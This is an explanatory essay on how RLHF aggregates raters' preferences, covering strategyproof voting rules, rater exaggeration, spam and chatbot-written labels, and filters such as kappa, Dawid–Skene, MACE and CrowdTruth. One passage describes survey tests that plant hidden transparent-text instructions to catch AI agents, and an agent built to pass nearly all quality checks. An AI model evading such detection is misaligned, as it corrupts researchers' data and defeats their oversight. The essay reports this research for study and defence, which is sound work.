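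The proof treats an election as an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a reply, and each rater gives a reward of 1 to her favourite, slightly less than 1 to her second choice and almost 0 to the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if such a rule can produce three or more outcomes, it always picks whichever of them one particular voter, the dictator, likes best. Suppose the dictator ranks reply A first and B second, while the other nine raters rank B first and give A almost 0. The rule picks A, which has a total reward of about 1, although B's total is nearly 10. A rule that can produce only two outcomes needs no dictator, but the raters may dislike both.

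The problem remains when the rule uses chance. Another theorem by Gibbard implies that a randomised strategyproof rule must pick at random among rules that either let one rater decide or allow only two outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider raters who all have different favourites but share a second choice that they like nearly as much. Such a rule will usually pick one rater's favourite and miss the compromise. Real raters may seldom disagree in exactly this way, so developers can't tell from this bound how much worse a strategyproof method would do on ordinary data.

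### The pessimistic median

To get around the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and return to the median. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights separately using the standard method of maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and calculates a margin of error for each estimate. For every feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

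The algorithm would be strategyproof if it knew every rater's weights exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can change each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible if the median is negative. As with a single score, a rater who likes warmth can't raise a negative median for warmth by exaggerating her own weight.

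In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the weights from comparisons, and a small error can turn a positive median into a negative one. This leaves some incentive to lie. With high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

In this limit, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, k is the number of raters and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The factor κ is larger if the rater's comparisons cover only part of what a model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit.

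The algorithm also approaches the best average reward as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but it needs a lot of data. Part of the possible shortfall is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

The assumptions are also demanding. Developers must know all the relevant features in advance, and each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of them. A model must be able to vary the features independently, which is hard for features like detail and length because more detailed answers are usually longer.

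The more serious problem for minorities is that the algorithm relies on the median being close to the average. In a large group, the two are close if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. If 80% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 9, the average is 1 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would then remove the feature, even though its average weight is positive. It takes away the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring strong feelings, including those reported honestly.

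### Answering in proportion to raters' votes

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find strategyproof rules for a simpler problem, in which raters report their preferences directly and the model faces a series of queries, each a choice between two replies. One solution is to hold a separate vote on each query. The vote counts only which reply each rater prefers, so raters can't exaggerate, and an extra vote for a reply must never make the model less likely to give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honesty is always a best strategy under these conditions. Majority voting meets them, and so does a rule that blocks a reply whenever 30% of raters call it harmful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to choices among three or more options.

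Random dictatorship also meets the conditions. For each query, the system draws one rater at random and answers as she would. If eight of ten raters prefer reply A and two prefer reply B, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. A rater who prefers B has no reason to lie, because her label matters only if the system draws her, and then an honest label gets her the reply she wants. Developers don't need a separate model for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with varying answers can match the random draw's effects on raters' welfare, exactly or as closely as developers wish.

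Under random dictatorship, a minority of two in ten gets its preferred reply a fifth of the time, whereas under majority voting it never would. But its members can't increase that share by showing that they care strongly about an issue. Suppose nine raters slightly prefer a reply that would seriously harm the tenth. The system still gives that reply 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total welfare.

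They also calculated how the rule would perform on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. It lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, because in these datasets a few people with intense preferences rarely faced a mildly opposed majority. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies were worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random. The calculations for chatbot replies described each person's preferences with only 15 features, so they may have missed concerns that few people share.

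Wojtowicz and colleagues tried to prevent such harm by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. This lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. The rule gives these people extra weight based on their reported preferences. A few raters could therefore cause a similar loss for everyone else by overstating how much a model would harm them.

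### When the incentive to lie returns

Sampling answers in proportion to labels gives raters no reason to lie, but averaging the labels does. Suppose three people rate a reply's harmfulness at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100, and the developer blocks any reply with an average above 50. The average is 40, so the developer allows the reply. If the third person wants to block it, she can report 100, which raises the average to 53. If the developer instead drew one of the three ratings at random and blocked the reply if that rating was above 50, the third person would gain nothing by reporting 100 instead of 60.

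A cut-off doesn't create an incentive to lie when raters only answer yes or no, but with three or more options, picking the most popular one can. Suppose five raters prefer A, four prefer B, and two prefer C with B as their second choice. A wins with five votes, but if the two who prefer C vote for B, B wins with six. The same lie would hurt them if the system sampled its answers, because the model would give B where it would otherwise have given C, their favourite.

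### Why RLHF can resemble both sampling and a Borda count

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, ordinary RLHF already gives people the same average welfare as random dictatorship, which answers each query by picking a rater at random and copying her choice. This seems to conflict with the Borda result, which implies that RLHF rewards misreporting.

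The two results are compatible because they describe different uses of the same scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two replies with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so if eight of ten raters prefer A, the model gives A 80% of the time. The Borda result matters most when developers train the model to find the highest-scoring reply.

Real training lies between these cases. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the result of training:

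π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the model gave reply y before this stage of training, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 80% of the time when β is 1, 94% when β is 2 and 99.9% when β is 5. As β increases, the model comes closer to always giving the Borda winner, so a rater has more to gain by ranking her favourite's main rival below replies she considers worse.

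Even when β is 1, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if raters always pick the reply they prefer. A rater who mildly prefers reply A, and would honestly pick it in 80% of comparisons, can make the model give it more often by picking it every time. She may also gain by lying if the training prompts differ from the ones users send. For example, she might call a harmless reply harmful to change what the model learns about other prompts.

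### Rules that limit the gain from lying

Because strategyproof rules can have such serious drawbacks, some economists look for rules under which people gain only a little by lying. They measure this with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which anyone can multiply her utility by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies rules for dividing a budget among projects. Each voter lists the projects she approves of, and her utility is the share of the budget those projects receive. The paper isn't about AI, but a model that mixes several styles of answer poses a similar problem, where a rater's utility is how often she gets a style she likes.

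The egalitarian rule extends the max-min objective by then helping the next worst-off voter, and so on. Aziz and colleagues prove that its incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects. The Nash rule maximises the product of the voters' utilities, and its incentive ratio is 2, however many voters or projects there are. Even if voters coordinate their lies, they can't all more than double their utilities.

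The example of the groups that want a 2 and a 7 shows one reason for the difference. Let each group's satisfaction be 5 minus its distance from the result. If group A reports half its true satisfaction, the max-min result again moves from 4.5 to 3.67. The Nash result stays at 4.5, because halving one group's satisfaction halves the product for every possible result, so the same result still has the largest product.

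Other lies still work under the Nash rule. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, seven voters divide a budget among projects a, b and c. Two approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The egalitarian rule splits the budget equally between a and c, so every voter has a utility of 1/2. If the voter who approves b and c claims to approve only b, each project gets a third and her utility rises to 2/3. Under the Nash rule, the same lie raises her utility from 1/3 to 3/7. She gains 33% under the egalitarian rule and 29% under the Nash rule, so the two rules can be almost equally open to manipulation in a small group.

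The gap was much wider in simulations with 100 voters and ten projects. Under both rules, 97% or more of the simulated votes had at least one voter who could gain by lying. The voter with the most to gain could increase her utility by an average of 11% to 18% under the Nash rule, depending on how the simulation generated preferences, and by 73% or 74% under the egalitarian rule. Aziz and colleagues also prove that an incentive ratio of 2 is the lowest possible for several broad classes of fair rules.

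These results suggest that developers could reduce the reward for exaggeration by maximising the product of groups' utilities instead of the lowest utility. One obstacle is that the product depends on what counts as zero utility. Budget shares have a natural zero, but utilities estimated from comparisons between replies don't, because comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores.

Rules that rank every option, as a reward model does, face a further limit. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that voters want the final ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs of options as possible. Lederer proves that no rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences can then be strategyproof if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The Borda count has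 an infinite incentive ratio in this setting, but this can reflect a small gain, because the ratio is infinite whenever lying gets any agreement for a voter who would otherwise have had none.

### Evidence from people who rate AI outputs

There is very little direct evidence that raters misreport to steer AI models. A limited search found no study documenting it, although such studies may exist. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but give no real example.

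*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that raters' choices depend on what they believe about the system they are training. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car. The researchers told the control group that their choices would help improve the car, and changed other participants' beliefs about what it could do. This change significantly affected which videos those participants preferred. It is not evidence of misreporting, because a person who adjusts her choice to a system's abilities may be sincere.

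Unreliable ratings are much easier to find than strategic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings lean in one direction, but this doesn't show that anyone was trying to steer a model. Filtering out inconsistent raters would do little against a strategic rater, who may well be more consistent than an honest one because she never makes an exception.

Most paid raters also have less reason to exaggerate than the subjects in the laboratory experiments on averaging. Misreporting is probably more likely when raters care about the outcome and know the aggregation rule, for instance if a company invites advocacy groups to help shape a model and promises to protect whichever group is worst off. Researchers could test this by giving similar raters the same items, telling some that the majority's answer will count and others that the worst-off group will get priority, and comparing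 their labels.

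## How low-effort labels pass for minority opinion

Careless raters are common, even if few raters try to steer a model. When real dissent is rare, a few careless raters can unintentionally produce most of the dissenting labels in a dataset.

### How much recorded dissent is noise

Suppose a large pool of raters judges whether a reply is harmful, and 8% of them answer yes or no at random without reading it. Of the careful 92%, 2% say yes. These dissenters supply 1.84% of all labels (0.92 × 2%). Half of the random labels are also yes, which adds 4%. Yes labels therefore make up 5.84% of the total, almost three times the 2% rate among careful raters, and about 68% of them (4 out of 5.84) are random.

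Now suppose 40% of the careful raters say yes. They supply 36.8% of all labels, and the random raters again add 4%. Recorded dissent is 40.8%, close to the true 40%, and only about 10% of it is noise.

In general, let p be the share of careful raters who dissent, s the share of labels given without reading, and g the probability that such a label happens to be the minority answer. Then

recorded dissent = (1 − s)p + sg

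noise share = sg / ((1 − s)p + sg)

The chance g that a low-effort label matches a given minority answer is 1/2 for coin flips and 1/k for random picks among k options. If 8% of labels are coin flips and fewer than about 4.3% of careful raters dissent, most recorded dissent is noise.

With only a handful of raters per item, developers usually see a single yes rather than these percentages. If five raters from the pool judge the first reply, the chance of at least one yes is 10% when all raters are careful and 26% when 8% of them answer at random.

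A developer who knows s, the share of labels that are spam, and g, the share of spam labels that record dissent, can calculate the true share of dissent as (recorded dissent − sg)/(1 − s). But when dissent is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the guess for s. If recorded dissent is 5.84% and g is 50%, guessing that s is 8% gives the correct 2%, while guessing 6% gives 3% and guessing 10% gives 0.9%.

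### Spammers who repeat one answer

If the careless 8% always give the majority's answer, g is 0 and recorded dissent falls from 2% to 1.84% on the first reply and from 40% to 36.8% on the second. This kind of fixed spam hides minority opinion, but the distortion is much milder than the false dissent created by random spam, since fixed spam removes only 8% of the dissent, whatever its size.

A fixed spammer, however, gives the same answer whatever the majority thinks. Someone who always clicks "not harmful" hides dissent about harmless replies but creates false dissent about harmful ones. Suppose 98% of careful raters call a reply harmful, and the 8% of all raters who are spammers say it isn't. Recorded dissent then rises from 2% to 9.84%, more than if the spammers had answered at random. In pairwise comparisons, a rater who always picks the reply on the left is in effect answering at random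 if the developer shuffles the order.

Entropy measures how spread out the labels are. If p_i is the share of labels that give answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

It is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when two answers split the labels evenly.

| What the careless 8% do | Recorded dissent (true share 2%) | Entropy | Recorded dissent (true share 40%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
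| Nothing (all raters careful) | 2% | 0.14 | 40% | 0.97 |
| Answer at random | 5.84% | 0.32 | 40.8% | 0.98 |
| Always give the majority answer | 1.84% | 0.13 | 36.8% | 0.95 |
| Always give the minority answer | 9.84% | 0.46 | 44.8% | 0.99 |

Random spam more than doubles the entropy of the nearly unanimous item but barely changes that of the divided one. A developer who uses entropy to find contested items will therefore select many that careful raters all agree on. This also happens with rating scales. If every careful rater gives a reply 4 out of 5 and 8% of raters answer at random, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits and a few labels appear at each end of the scale.

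### The effect on a max-min objective

A max-min objective gives priority to whichever group is worst off, so it matters which group the spammers are in. Suppose developers measure how badly off each group is by the share of a model's replies it calls harmful. The true figures are 30% for group X and 26% for group Y, so X should get priority. If a fifth of Y's labels are random, Y's figure rises to 30.8% and Y gets priority instead. Y also gets priority if a fifth of X's labels come from people who always click "not harmful", because X's figure then drops to 24%.

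Random spam could do more damage if an algorithm groups raters by their comparisons and puts the spammers together. Random picks favour no reply, so this group's estimated reward stays the same whatever the model writes, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies. If the developers set every group's reward to zero at the starting point, any training pushes the spammers' score below zero and makes them the worst-off group if the other groups gain. An objective that maximises the worst-off group's score is then highest when the model is left untrained.

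Developers would probably notice a model that never improved, but they might miss a milder case in which a group includes both honest raters and spammers. The spammers' labels make the group's preferences look weaker than they are, so the penalty for drift outweighs those preferences sooner.

### Bogus answers in opinion polls

Pollsters have studied the same problem on a larger scale, sometimes with questions whose true answer they know. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 experiment in which the organisation asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The experiment used an opt-in poll, which people sign up for themselves, usually for a small reward. The true share of people with such a licence rounds to zero, but 12% of adults under 30 said yes. So did 24% of respondents who described themselves as Hispanic,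 compared with 2% of everyone else.

In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The next month Pew put the same question to its own panel, recruited through random sampling of home addresses, and 3% of under-30s agreed. By the formula, if bogus respondents agreed half the time, about 36% of the supposed under-30s in the opt-in poll would have to be bogus to raise 3% to 20%. If they always agreed, it would take about 18%.

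The opt-in poll also found that 48% of respondents under 30 opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's panel. If 36% of respondents had answered by coin flip and the rest had matched Pew's panel, opposition would have been only about 33%. Either the bogus answers leaned toward opposition, or the genuine young respondents in the two polls also differed.

There is good evidence that bogus answers tend in one direction. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. It classed respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the opt-in and crowdsourced samples but 1% of the panels recruited by address.

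Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, his predecessor's health care law. Some wrote "Great product" whatever the question, as if they were taking a market research survey. Excluding the bogus respondents lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two to four points, but barely changed the figures for party membership. Careless chatbot raters might lean towards praise for the same reason.

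Bogus respondents don't spread evenly across groups, so even an overall share of 4% to 7% could help explain the Holocaust result. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and survey errors for these groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population. A developer who keeps one label per group could therefore end up with the most spam in the labels for the groups that the method is meant to protect.

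Careless answers can also hide real differences between groups. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. People who used private servers that can mask their location gave far more low-quality answers than valid respondents did. The correlation between party and political ideology was 0.45 in this group, compared with 0.86 among valid respondents.

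Pollsters still can't measure the share of bogus respondents very precisely. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of screening the same 11,114 people. The counts in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for this study imply that trap questions would have removed 18% of them, an automated screening service 48%, and matching to voter records 64%. Matching made the results less accurate because it removed valid respondents. When estimates of s vary this much, a developer can't reliably subtract the noise from a small minority.

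### Why raters give low effort

Most crowd workers earn a fixed amount per task, so a person who works twice as fast earns twice as much per hour. In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood explain that this is a bigger problem for opinions than for facts, because a customer can check factual work against known answers, but an opinion has no correct answer. Checking also takes time, each task costs only a few cents, and workers who are refused payment can post bad reviews of the customer. Many customers therefore approve everything in bulk, which inflates workers' approval ratings. Ahler and colleagues fear that dishonest answers could become the norm, because careful workers earn nothing extra.

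In three surveys between 2018 and 2020, Ahler and colleagues judged 25% to 35% of the MTurk data to be of doubtful quality. Some of it came from suspicious internet addresses, and some from people who claimed two or more unusual things, such as belonging to a gang and having an artificial limb. The share who seemed to be joking or careless roughly tripled over the period. But Ahler and colleagues concede that people with disabilities may be more common on MTurk than elsewhere, so counting unusual claims could also flag honest members of a minority.

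Automation increases the reward for careless work. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone earns $30,000 a month by running five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey.

Honest raters give low-effort labels too. People asked to agree or disagree tend to agree when the question is confusing or they have no opinion, so an honest but confused rater labels like a fixed spammer, who gives every item the same label. Tiredness presumably has similar effects, though the evidence is thin. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) doubled the length and pay of a five-minute survey and found no increase in suspected use of AI to write answers, but many raters work for much longer than ten minutes at a stretch.

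In the formula, s is the share of labels that are careless, regardless of how many raters produced them. If eight raters in a hundred never read anything, s is 8%, and the developer could in principle find and remove them. If all hundred raters skim 8% of their items, s is still 8%, but removing raters won't help.

### Raters who let a language model answer

A rater can now paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. How often people do this depends greatly on where researchers recruit them. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey about drones and privacy on two platforms and recorded when people copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research, and 84% of 49 on MTurk. At about the same time, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records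 from 928 Prolific participants and put the share at around 9%, despite measures to deter it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, compared seven platforms. They chose five tests that people rarely failed but AI agents (programs that complete a survey by themselves) often did. For example, some questions contained instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The figure was 6% on Prolific and 41% for MTurk workers, and the other platforms fell in between. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

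Researchers disagree about how many of these respondents are AI agents and how many are people using a chatbot. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing checks in a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members.

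*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* supports the critics. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents and detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses but 1% or less elsewhere. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered mattered several times more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded this research and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues ran their own tests and also found a low rate on Prolific and a high one on MTurk.

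The evidence about people who rate AI outputs is less direct. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these researchers, 58 had collected answers to evaluate model outputs, and 44 of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers. That count doesn't measure what share of raters use AI, and some of the other 56 researchers may have received such answers without noticing.

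### Do attention checks catch AI-written answers?

Attention checks catch some people who use AI, even when a chatbot could have passed the check. Xu and Malkin included a comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

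The Prolific keystroke study fits this explanation. Participants whose text seemed to come from AI outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their answers to questionnaires were less consistent. If raters behave the same way, a developer who asks for a label and a written reason could receive a careless label with a thoughtful reason.

A check for unusually fast work may not catch annotators who use AI. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Suspected cases fell from four in 50 to none when Prolific participants were asked not to use AI, but this could also be chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then low quality, such as a "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

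### Does AI narrow the range of answers?

AI-written answers resemble one another more than people's own answers do. Xu and Malkin measured similarity in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1, and found an average of 0.54 among suspected AI answers and 0.35 among the rest. The suspected AI answers also covered more themes, with a median of four compared with one. But the suspected AI users were less likely to ask drone operators to delete their data, a request that made up 11% of their themes and 30% of the other participants'.

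Multiple-choice answers can also become less varied. For Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), researchers had a language model answer survey questions in place of American adults. The model's answers implied that 98% of Americans think China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, when the real share is 42%. None of the AI respondents chose either of the two negative answers when asked how well "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump, while 35% of real people did.

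These figures suggest that copied chatbot answers would act like fixed spam and hide minority views, but they don't measure the effect on labels, because raters may edit or ignore a chatbot's answer. Copied answers could also inflate a minority view, because the model's most common answer isn't always the majority's. In the synthetic poll, 77% of respondents said that Canada's influence was getting weaker, compared with 23% of real Americans. If 8% of raters copied answers from this model, the recorded share would rise from 23% to about 27%. If most raters copied them, the minority view would become the majority label.

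It can be hard to tell whether removing AI-written answers corrects the results or distorts them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Ratings averaged 2.47 among people who failed the AI tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Excluding the suspected AI answers lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the 0.85 among people tested in person. They conclude that the suspect answers had inflated the ratings. But people who use AI to fill in surveys may sincerely believe there is nothing wrong with it, so removing their answers would also remove a real minority opinion.

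## What agreement-based filters remove

Developers often try to remove spammers' careless labels with agreement-based filters, which score each rater by how closely her labels match other people's and discard everything labelled by the lowest-scoring raters. These filters are easy to apply because they need only the labels. But an honest rater with unusual opinions also scores low, so a filter can remove the dissent that the developer wanted to keep.

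A small example shows how the standard filters score such a rater. Ten raters each judge the same ten replies as harmful or harmless. Eight ordinary raters all label the two replies that swear at the user harmful and the other eight harmless. The ninth rater, a dissenter, doesn't mind the swearing and labels only three other replies harmful, because they repeat a stereotype about her community. The tenth is a fixed spammer who clicks "harmless" ten times without reading. The dissenter matches the majority label on five replies, and the spammer on eight.

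### Average pairwise kappa

Simply counting matches favours anyone who sticks to the commonest answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the matches that two raters would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance if each kept her own mix of answers but assigned those answers to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

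The dissenter agrees with each ordinary rater on half the replies. She says "harmful" 30% of the time and they say it 20% of the time, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.62, and kappa is −0.32. The spammer agrees with each ordinary rater on 80% of replies, but anyone who always says "harmless" would agree that often by chance, so his kappa is 0. The filter averages each rater's kappa with the other nine. The ordinary raters get 0.74, the spammer 0 and the dissenter −0.28, so a developer who removes the lowest scorer removes the dissenter.

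Kappa is calculated without correct answers, so a filter based on it judges each rater's labels against the other raters' labels instead. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that removing the rater who agrees least always raises the average agreement, however good her labels are. The developer therefore has no criterion for stopping before only one rater is left.

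### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that estimates the true answers and the raters' errors together. It assumes that every item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed pattern of errors. For each rater m, the model estimates θ_m(j | k), the probability that the rater gives answer j when the true answer is k.

The calculation usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step uses the current answers to estimate each rater's errors:

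θ_m(j | k) = (items with true answer k that rater m labelled j) / (items with true answer k)

The other step uses those error rates to update the answers. The probability that an item's true answer is k is proportional to

π_k × θ_1(label from rater 1 | k) × θ_2(label from rater 2 | k) × …

where π_k is the overall share of items whose answer is k. The steps repeat until the numbers settle. An item's answer can be uncertain along the way, in which case it counts as a fraction of an item in the first formula.

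In the example, the eight ordinary raters outweigh everyone else, so the model's answers are the majority labels. The dissenter says "harmful" for neither of the two replies the majority labeled harmful and for three of the eight it labeled harmless. The model therefore treats her "harmful" labels, including those about the stereotypes, as evidence that a reply is harmless.

How she ranks depends on how the developer turns the error rates into a score. By accuracy, she gets 50% and the spammer gets 80%. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, propose a different score for yes-or-no labels:

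S = (α + β − 1)²

Here α is the share of true yes items that the rater labels yes, and β is the share of true no items that she labels no. The score is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for anyone whose answers are unrelated to the truth, whether she flips a coin or repeats one answer. It ranks the dissenter (0.14) above the spammer (0), but it does so because her labels tend to be the reverse of the majority's. Raykar and Yu call such people malicious annotators, whose labels become useful once the model flips them.

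*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the Dawid–Skene model when raters have different, systematic biases. This works well if the biases are errors. But *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that if they are opinions, models of this kind can lead a developer to mistake good raters who systematically disagree for bad ones.

### MACE

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a model that Hovy and colleagues designed to find spammers. It also assumes one true answer per item, and adds that anyone who tries will give it. Each rater has a competence θ, the probability that she is trying on any given item. When she isn't trying, she picks a label according to a spamming strategy ξ, such as "always harmless" or "harmful a third of the time". The probability that she gives label a is therefore

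θ + (1 − θ) ξ(a) if a is the true answer, and (1 − θ) ξ(a) if it isn't.

The software from Hovy and colleagues estimates the rater competences and strategies that make the observed labels most probable. The researchers know that conscientious people make mistakes, but they leave this out to keep the model simple. The model therefore cannot represent a rater who reads carefully and disagrees, and it treats every departure from the inferred answer as spamming.

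MACE easily identifies the fixed spammer in the example. He labeled both harmful replies "harmless", and the strategy "always harmless" explains all ten of his labels, so MACE estimates his competence as 0. It also estimates the dissenter's competence as 0. She labeled the harmful replies "harmful" less often than the harmless ones, so her labels don't correlate positively with the inferred answers. The model best explains her labels as spamming throughout, with "harmful" picked 30% of the time.

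### CrowdTruth

CrowdTruth comes closest to accepting that raters can legitimately disagree. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, argue that an unclear item shouldn't make the people who labelled it look bad, and that bad raters shouldn't make a clear item look unclear. They therefore calculate the quality of raters, items and answer options together. A rater's quality score is a product:

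worker quality = worker–unit agreement × worker–worker agreement

Worker–worker agreement is a rater's average agreement with every other rater. Worker–unit agreement is the average agreement between a rater's label on each item and everyone else's combined labels for that item. Both averages give less weight to items on which raters disagree, and worker–worker agreement also gives less weight to low-quality raters. All the quality scores start at 1, and the software recalculates them until they stop changing.

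The comparisons use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For two raters who each pick one option, it is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. On a reply with swearing, the dissenter labels it "harmless", as does one of the other nine raters, while the remaining eight label it "harmful". Her similarity to the other nine raters' combined labels is 1/√(8² + 1²), or about 0.12. On a unanimous reply, it is 1.

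On the first pass, the ordinary raters get a quality score of 0.91, the spammer 0.65 and the dissenter 0.27. Later passes change the numbers, but the spammer still scores well above the dissenter.

The allowance for unclear items does little for a lone dissenter because it depends on other people disagreeing too. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes a case in which 19 of 20 raters choose one label and one chooses another. The near-unanimity makes the item look clear, so the lone rater gets a heavy penalty. The penalty is lower if the raters split evenly among the options. CrowdTruth has no single right answer, but it assumes that other raters will usually agree with a good rater. That assumption fails for dissenters on nearly unanimous items, where a single label may be the only record of a minority view.

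| | Ordinary rater | Dissenter | Fixed spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the majority label | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average kappa | 0.74 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Accuracy under Dawid–Skene | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Raykar and Yu's score | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| MACE competence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality, first pass | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

A milder dissenter, who agrees that the swearing is harmful and differs only about the three stereotypes, would do better under some of these methods. Her average kappa would be 0.36 and her MACE competence 0.63, both well above the spammer's 0. CrowdTruth would still score her below the spammer on the first pass, at 0.47 to his 0.61.

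### A test with real spammers

Small examples can't show how often this happens. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa, but not the Dawid–Skene model, on two datasets that recorded which raters were spammers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only these two, because most of the others had no record of who the spammers were or had lost their labels.

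One dataset was DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how people differ over chatbot safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Its 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The overall label for each conversation is safe, unsafe or unsure. Aroyo and colleagues marked 19 raters (15%) as low quality, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

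The other was a survey of workers' experiences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, by Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 questions, which 207 people answered on a seven-point scale. Two of the survey's researchers had labeled 40 of those people (19%) as spam after reading the written answers for incoherent text, sentences copied from the question and identical responses from supposedly different people.

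Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by each method's score and removed more and more of them from the bottom, with random removal as a comparison. At each stage they measured

- the accuracy of the filter, meaning the share of raters it correctly treated as spammers or non-spammers;
- the standard deviation of all the remaining labels, and the average entropy of the labels on each item, which both measure how much variety is left;
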